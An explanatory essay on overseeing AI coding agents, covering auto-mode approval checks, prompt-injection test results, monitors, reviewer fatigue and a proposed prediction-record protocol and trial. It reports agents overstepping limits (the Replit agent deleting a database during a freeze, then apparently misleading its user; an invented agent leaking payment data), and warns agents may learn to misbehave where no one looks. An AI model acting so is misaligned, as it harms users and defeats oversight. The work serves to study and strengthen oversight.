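A company could instead let software replace human review of routine actions. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands strongly supports this. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 of the 1,053. The real gain might be even smaller, because people who know that software is checking may check less themselves.

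Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm it contained and whether the user had asked for it. An unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or clearer instructions. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

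Automated checks may be particularly useful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its recent models with auto mode on. The models themselves may explain most of this result, since only about 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest ones even without additional safeguards. In a separate test with synthetic attacks, the automated check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

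In an August 2026 blog post about these results, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval. But he noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the security claims. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions include downloading a second, malicious package before running the tests. The command would look like ordinary preparation. Willison would rather run agents where they have no access to anything they could damage, which would protect the developer's payment history even if no one was paying attention.

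Most people in this debate don't treat automated checks and human oversight as alternatives. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) discuss auditing, monitoring and steering as ways for people to oversee agents, but argue that organisations also need other ways to govern agents' failures. Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes changes.

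It is hard to decide when a person should check an agent's work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) note that if people check only at the end, one early error can spoil everything after it and force the agent to start again, while confirming every step is tedious. They treat the choice as a scheduling problem and look for the schedule that takes the least time overall. If a company removes the routine prompts, it can ask people for more thought at the few points that remain.

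Fewer prompts could also leave people less prepared for the ones that matter. A developer who no longer sees individual commands will know less about how her agent usually works, so her predictions may get worse. She might also assume that anything the software lets through is sound. Auto mode looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's environment. It might well stop a script that deletes payment history, but code that ignores refunds or rounds every charge up to the next dollar falls outside those categories.

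## A working protocol, its costs, and a trial that would test it

When software takes over routine approvals, overseers can use the time they gain to write prediction records. The protocol below combines practices from medicine, aviation, software and science, and nobody has tested the combination. The overseer writes one record for each task before she sees the agent's plan. Software compares the record with what the agent does, and a rule she chose in advance determines which differences she has to inspect.

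### A database migration, from record to response

Suppose the developer has fixed the double charge and now wants an agent to move the company's payment history, about 1.2 million rows, to a new database and then connect the billing service to it. Before the agent proposes a plan, she fills in a form.

| Field | Her entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps | Create tables, copy rows, compare row counts, switch the billing service over | 70% |
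| Systems touched | Old database (reading only), new database, billing service's settings | 90% |
| Expected size | About 1.2 million rows copied, one settings file changed | 80% |
| Forbidden effects | Changing or deleting old rows, putting payment data anywhere else, touching the backups | Not a forecast |

The developer uses her confidence ratings to decide which failed forecasts to look at first. Her bans on certain effects are requirements, which she would keep even if she expected the agent to violate them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people rely on requirements like these, giving an agent rules, constraints and conditions for calling a human before it starts instead of monitoring each action. The developer's form includes some of these requirements, but it also records what she thinks will happen within the rules.

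An agent can violate a written prohibition. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the coding company Replit had deleted a user's database during a declared freeze on changes, despite instructions to wait for human approval. The developer should therefore also give her agent an account that can read the old database but can't change it.

When she submits the form, software timestamps it and blocks later edits, so she has to record any change of mind in a dated correction, as in a well-kept scientific registration. The agent shows its plan only after she has submitted the form. The plan lists the four steps she expected, and she approves it.

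Twenty minutes into the copying, the software reports a mismatch. The agent has written a file to the company's shared storage, which isn't among the systems she listed. The agent is moving the rows through a temporary file because that's faster. The command looked routine, and she would probably have approved it at a permission prompt. She opens the file and finds customers' payments in a folder that everyone in the company can read.

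*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts show commands rather than their effects on files. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The paper links uninformative prompts to 31 of the 290 reports it examines. The developer should predict effects, such as which systems the agent will write to, because she could predict a command correctly without knowing what it does.

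An accurate description of a single action may not be enough for an overseer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only the file's history reveals the problem. The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

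| What reviewers saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, plus a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the combined effect could be due to chance. The experiment also added the user's restriction and the log together, so it can't show whether rereading the restriction helps by itself. Rereading it takes almost no effort, though, so the developer's software should display the effects she has forbidden, word for word, beside any mismatch.

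Her rule for mismatches has three levels. If the agent only changes the order of the steps, the software logs it without interrupting her. If the agent uses an unlisted system or copies far more or fewer rows than she forecast, it has to pause until she reviews the evidence and writes a sentence about what she found. If the agent causes a forbidden effect, the run ends. Here she finds a forbidden effect while checking the unlisted system, so she stops the agent, deletes the file and checks who has opened it.

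She could tell the agent to carry on without the temporary file. But two of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found it inefficient and unreliable to correct an agent halfway through, and one preferred to update the prompt and start again. Restarting loses little here because the old database is intact and the billing service still uses it, which is a good reason to make the final switch a separate checkpoint.

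### A migration that went wrong

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes having an agent move a website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing. When the agent began to create a long list of resources, he realised that this made no sense and stopped it. He had a clear expectation and noticed the mismatch without having written anything down.

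He then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform file across, and didn't notice when the agent replaced the new one with it. The agent wrote that it would delete the resources through Terraform because that would be simpler. "That looked logical," he writes, and he let it proceed. But the file now listed his live systems, so the command deleted the database behind his online courses, with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon restored a copy a day later. Fortune (2026) traced the incident to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

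Before the clean-up, Grigorev might have predicted that the agent would delete only that evening's resources, one at a time. The switch to a bulk deletion would then have been a mismatch, and a rule that pauses the agent before any unannounced deletion would have given him a reason to check the file. The right prediction is easy to think of in hindsight, though. Deletion protection, which he has since turned on, would have required less foresight. He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

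### False alarms and time

The developer could instead predict each of the agent's actions. In an invented example, the agent carries out 20 tasks of 50 steps each, and 10 of the 1,000 steps are harmful. Detailed predictions for every step would flag 7 of the harmful steps, but also 20% of the 990 harmless ones. The coarser predictions, which she writes once per task and software checks against every step, would flag 5 of the harmful steps and 2% of the harmless ones.

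| | Detailed, for each step | Coarse, for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps flagged | 7 | 5 |
| Harmless steps flagged | 198 | about 20 |
| Total alarms | 205 | about 25 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3.4% | 20% |
| Writing time | 8 h 20 min | 1 h |
| Inspection time | 6 h 50 min | 50 min |

The times assume 30 seconds for each detailed prediction, three minutes for each coarse record and two minutes to inspect an alarm. Thirty seconds is fairly short, because volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took 16 to 39 seconds just to read a request and decide.

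With detailed predictions, she therefore finds two more harmful steps but spends more than 13 extra hours. That could be worthwhile if one of those steps would have erased the payment history. But the comparison assumes that she inspects the two-hundredth alarm as carefully as the first, after nearly all the earlier ones have turned out to be harmless.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges actions perfectly up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. In one version, with a capacity of 25 reviews, the reviewer and an automated filter together let through 57% of dangerous actions when the reviewer had to check every action, and 42% when the filter sent on only 64% of actions.

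Applying the same rule to the invented figures reverses the advantage of detailed predictions. If the developer can judge 25 alarms before she starts to tire, she recognises all 5 of the harmful steps that the coarse predictions flag. She recognises an average of only 2.6 of the 7 that the detailed predictions flag, if those 7 are spread evenly among the 205 alarms. Detailed predictions lead her to recognise more harmful steps only if she can judge more than about 110 alarms before tiring. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the break-even point is only an illustration. Still, an extra alarm can do harm if it uses up attention that a real one will need.

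The developer can keep one record per task and still check the agent's work before the end. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, with checks at intermediate points or a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the time people needed by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The experiment didn't test a check after every step, but one participant in an earlier interview study said they would rather do the task themselves than check that often. Intermediate checks will save less time as agents make fewer errors. A reasonable compromise is one record per task, plus a one-line prediction before any action the developer can't undo, such as switching off the old database.

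### Who fills in, compares and sees the record

Fixed fields make the comparison possible because a program can check a list of systems or a row count, but can't reliably check "a careful, minimal migration". In science, too, detailed templates tended to produce plans that other people could follow. But people soon learn to fill in a form without thinking. It would help to add one line of free text where the developer says what would surprise her most. No program needs to check it, but a colleague who reads it can tell whether she thought about this particular task.

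The comparison should rely on a record of what the agent did rather than on the agent's own account. After the Replit agent deleted the database, it appeared to mislead its user about whether he could recover the data, according to Fortune. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time, and very confident about them.

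Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's real actions and tracks which files the agent made from which others. The monitor caught 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When it could block actions, one small agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104.

The monitor can also return "unknown" when part of the history is missing, and the developer's software should do the same. Otherwise it might report a match only because a system she didn't list keeps no log. In the experiment, the monitor blocked unknown cases, and the agents completed only 77% of the harmless tasks when some of the history was missing. Sending unknown cases to a person would let the agents complete more of these tasks, but would also add to the alarms.

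Someone still has to decide whether a mismatch matters. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that this person not benefit from approval, which rules out the developer. A small team can't spare a second person for every alarm, but it could have a colleague review alarms about irreversible actions and a random sample of the rest.

The agent should see the forbidden effects but not the forecasts. It needs to know the requirements to meet them. If it can also read what the overseer expects, it may conform to her expectations, much as an AI repeated physicians' diagnoses after it had seen them. Withholding the forecasts might also withhold useful advice, such as "copy the rows directly". If she wants the agent to follow a particular method, she should put it in the instructions and stop counting it as a prediction.

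### How the protocol could fail, and how to tell

After a month, the developer may be pasting the same entries into every form, so that her writing time falls from minutes to seconds and her predictions become too broad to be wrong. One test is to compare last week's record with this week's log. If last week's record fits that log as well as this week's record does, neither record is specific to its task. The test works best on tasks that differ, because similar tasks will produce similar records.

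It is harder to prevent an overseer from copying her predictions from the agent's plan. Software can withhold the plan until she submits the form, but she may already have discussed the task with the agent at length. Some developers have one agent research a specification and another turn it into a prompt for the agent that does the work, so they have few expectations of their own by the time the work begins. Copied predictions tend to share the plan's wording and order of steps, and to contain details that the overseer had no other way to know. If she has already seen the plan, she should say so in the record.

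It is hard to tell from the records alone whether she is explaining mismatches away. Even with coarse predictions, four out of five alarms in the invented example were harmless, so someone who dismisses most of them may be doing a good job. It is more suspicious if she closes an alarm without opening the file in question, or if her reason repeats the agent's explanation. Grigorev's "that looked logical", for example, was a response to the agent's argument for deleting everything.

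The overseer might also correctly predict something harmful, such as the agent pausing the nightly backups. Her prediction would match what the agent did, so the software has to check for forbidden effects separately. If she forgot to forbid the pause, nobody may notice the problem until it causes an incident. Before submitting the form, she should therefore ask herself whether she would accept each thing she has predicted.

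A more direct test is a seeded error, a known fault that someone plants in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches it. A company could add a system that the developer didn't predict to one log, and a faulty calculation to a file that she expected the agent to change. If she dismisses the extra system, she is explaining mismatches away. She may be relying too much on matches if she misses the faulty calculation. The software should show her each fault without letting it run, and tell her afterwards that it was planted.

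The choice of faults largely determines the result, as it did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with silent defects. A company that plants easier faults each month will see its catch rate rise even if its overseers get no better. It should draw the faults at random from a fixed collection that includes difficult ones.

The same experiment offers some guidance on measures that are easier to collect. Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating. Keyboard activity would be a poor measure of attention, because someone who isn't typing may be reading carefully. People who fixed a defect spent 62% of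 their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

### Using records when feedback trains a model

Prediction records might also help companies interpret the human feedback they use to train AI systems. This training makes highly rated behaviour more common, which goes wrong when people misunderstand what they are rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes rewarded the hand for merely staying in front of the ball, because in the video it seemed to be holding the ball.

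Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe behaviour as a set of features and assume that a person's rating is a weighted sum:

rating = sum over all features of (believed strength × value to the person)

The true value of the behaviour has the same form, with the actual strength in place of the believed one. Suppose the developer values copying all the payments at +1 and deleting old ones at −5. An agent does both, so the run is worth −4 to her, but she misses the deletion and rates it +1. Ordinary training would treat the whole run as worth +1. If the company knew that she believed the agent had only copied the payments, it could conclude that copying is worth +1 and leave the value of deletion open. If the agent did both again, and she noticed the deletion and rated the run −4, the company could then infer that deletion is worth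 −5.

More generally, Lang and Forré prove that ratings are enough to work out the value of every possible run if the evaluator's beliefs cover the combinations of features that can occur. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, as it did after the developer's first rating.

A prediction record shows what the overseer believed before the agent acted, but this method also needs a record of what she believed afterwards, because her rating depends on it. The form would need another line at approval for what she thinks the agent did. Even then, nobody has a complete list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré consider exact models of belief unrealistic and suggest approximating them with large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they have not tested this.

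Using the records in training also carries a risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may learn which failures people are likely to detect, and then misbehave only where nobody looks. Records that pair overseers' beliefs with the truth would be a good guide to those places. A company could use the records to correct ratings, but it should not train the agent on the records themselves.

### A trial

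A useful trial would have to separate the effect of predicting from the effects of spending more time on a task and of having software highlight unusual changes. It would randomly split developers who already use coding agents into four groups, and each group would supervise the same 20 tasks over a working day.

| Group | What the overseer does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | Reviews each plan and finished change, then approves or rejects it |
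| Prediction first | Fills in the form before seeing the plan, then reviews the work with mismatches highlighted |
| Same questions afterwards | Sees the work, says what she would have predicted, then reviews it with mismatches highlighted |
| Automated check | Reviews only what the software blocks |

People who answer the questions afterwards do about as much thinking as those who predict, but they already know what the agent did. If they catch as many errors as the predictors, a company could drop the predictions and ask better questions during review. The experiment with schoolchildren and numerical facts used a similar comparison. All four groups should get the same list of forbidden effects, since otherwise the trial might only show that having the list helps.

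Each person's tasks would contain a few seeded errors at random positions. Some should be actions that a sensible forecast would leave out, such as deleting rows. Others should be faults in files that everyone expects the agent to change, to test whether people check less carefully when the agent changes the files they predicted. The errors should be rare because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, habituation matters more when violations are uncommon. Half of the requests in their own study were harmful. The sessions also have to be long enough for habituation to develop. In Anthropic's test, people caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and a short trial would miss most of that decline.

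The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the catch rate under ordinary approval is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, and predicting first doubles it to about 27%. With one seeded error per person, the usual formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.136 × 0.864 + 0.27 × 0.73) / (0.27 − 0.136)² ≈ 137

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Detecting a rise to only 20% would require about 530 people per group. Anthropic's figure comes from single commands, and people may catch more errors when they review plans and finished changes, so a pilot study should measure the starting rate first.

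Testing whether the order matters would take more people. If those who answer afterwards catch 20% of the errors and those who predict first catch 27%, the trial needs about 570 people per group. Planting several errors per session would reduce this number, but not proportionally, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the others. With five errors per session and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between one person's results, about 250 people per group would be enough. That is still a large trial, but Anthropic recruited 1,053 testers for its own. Planting many more errors would backfire because participants would start looking for them.

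The trial also has to count wrongly rejected work. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this in a test of AI supervisors. The supervisor gets a checkpoint before each irreversible action and can replace one action during the run. Stepping in when the agent would have succeeded counts against the supervisor, as does letting a mistake through. In a trial with human overseers, the researchers should also add up the time overseers spend writing predictions, reviewing work and investigating false alarms.

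The researchers would have to decide how many false alarms are worth one prevented disaster. Turan weights a catastrophic miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, but chose that ratio rather than measuring it. Reporting results for several ratios would be better, because a bank and a company that builds prototypes will choose different ones. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. In Turan's study, three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on 125 actions (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Several people should therefore grade the seeded errors before the trial starts, and the researchers should leave out any that the graders dispute.

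The automated check will probably catch most of the obviously dangerous commands, as it did in Anthropic's test. The researchers could run it for the other three groups without showing anyone the results, to find out which errors only people catch. Predicting first adds little if it mostly helps people catch commands that the check would have blocked anyway. It would be worth the developer's three minutes if it helped her find errors the check lets through, such as payment data in a shared folder or a charge the agent has rounded up.
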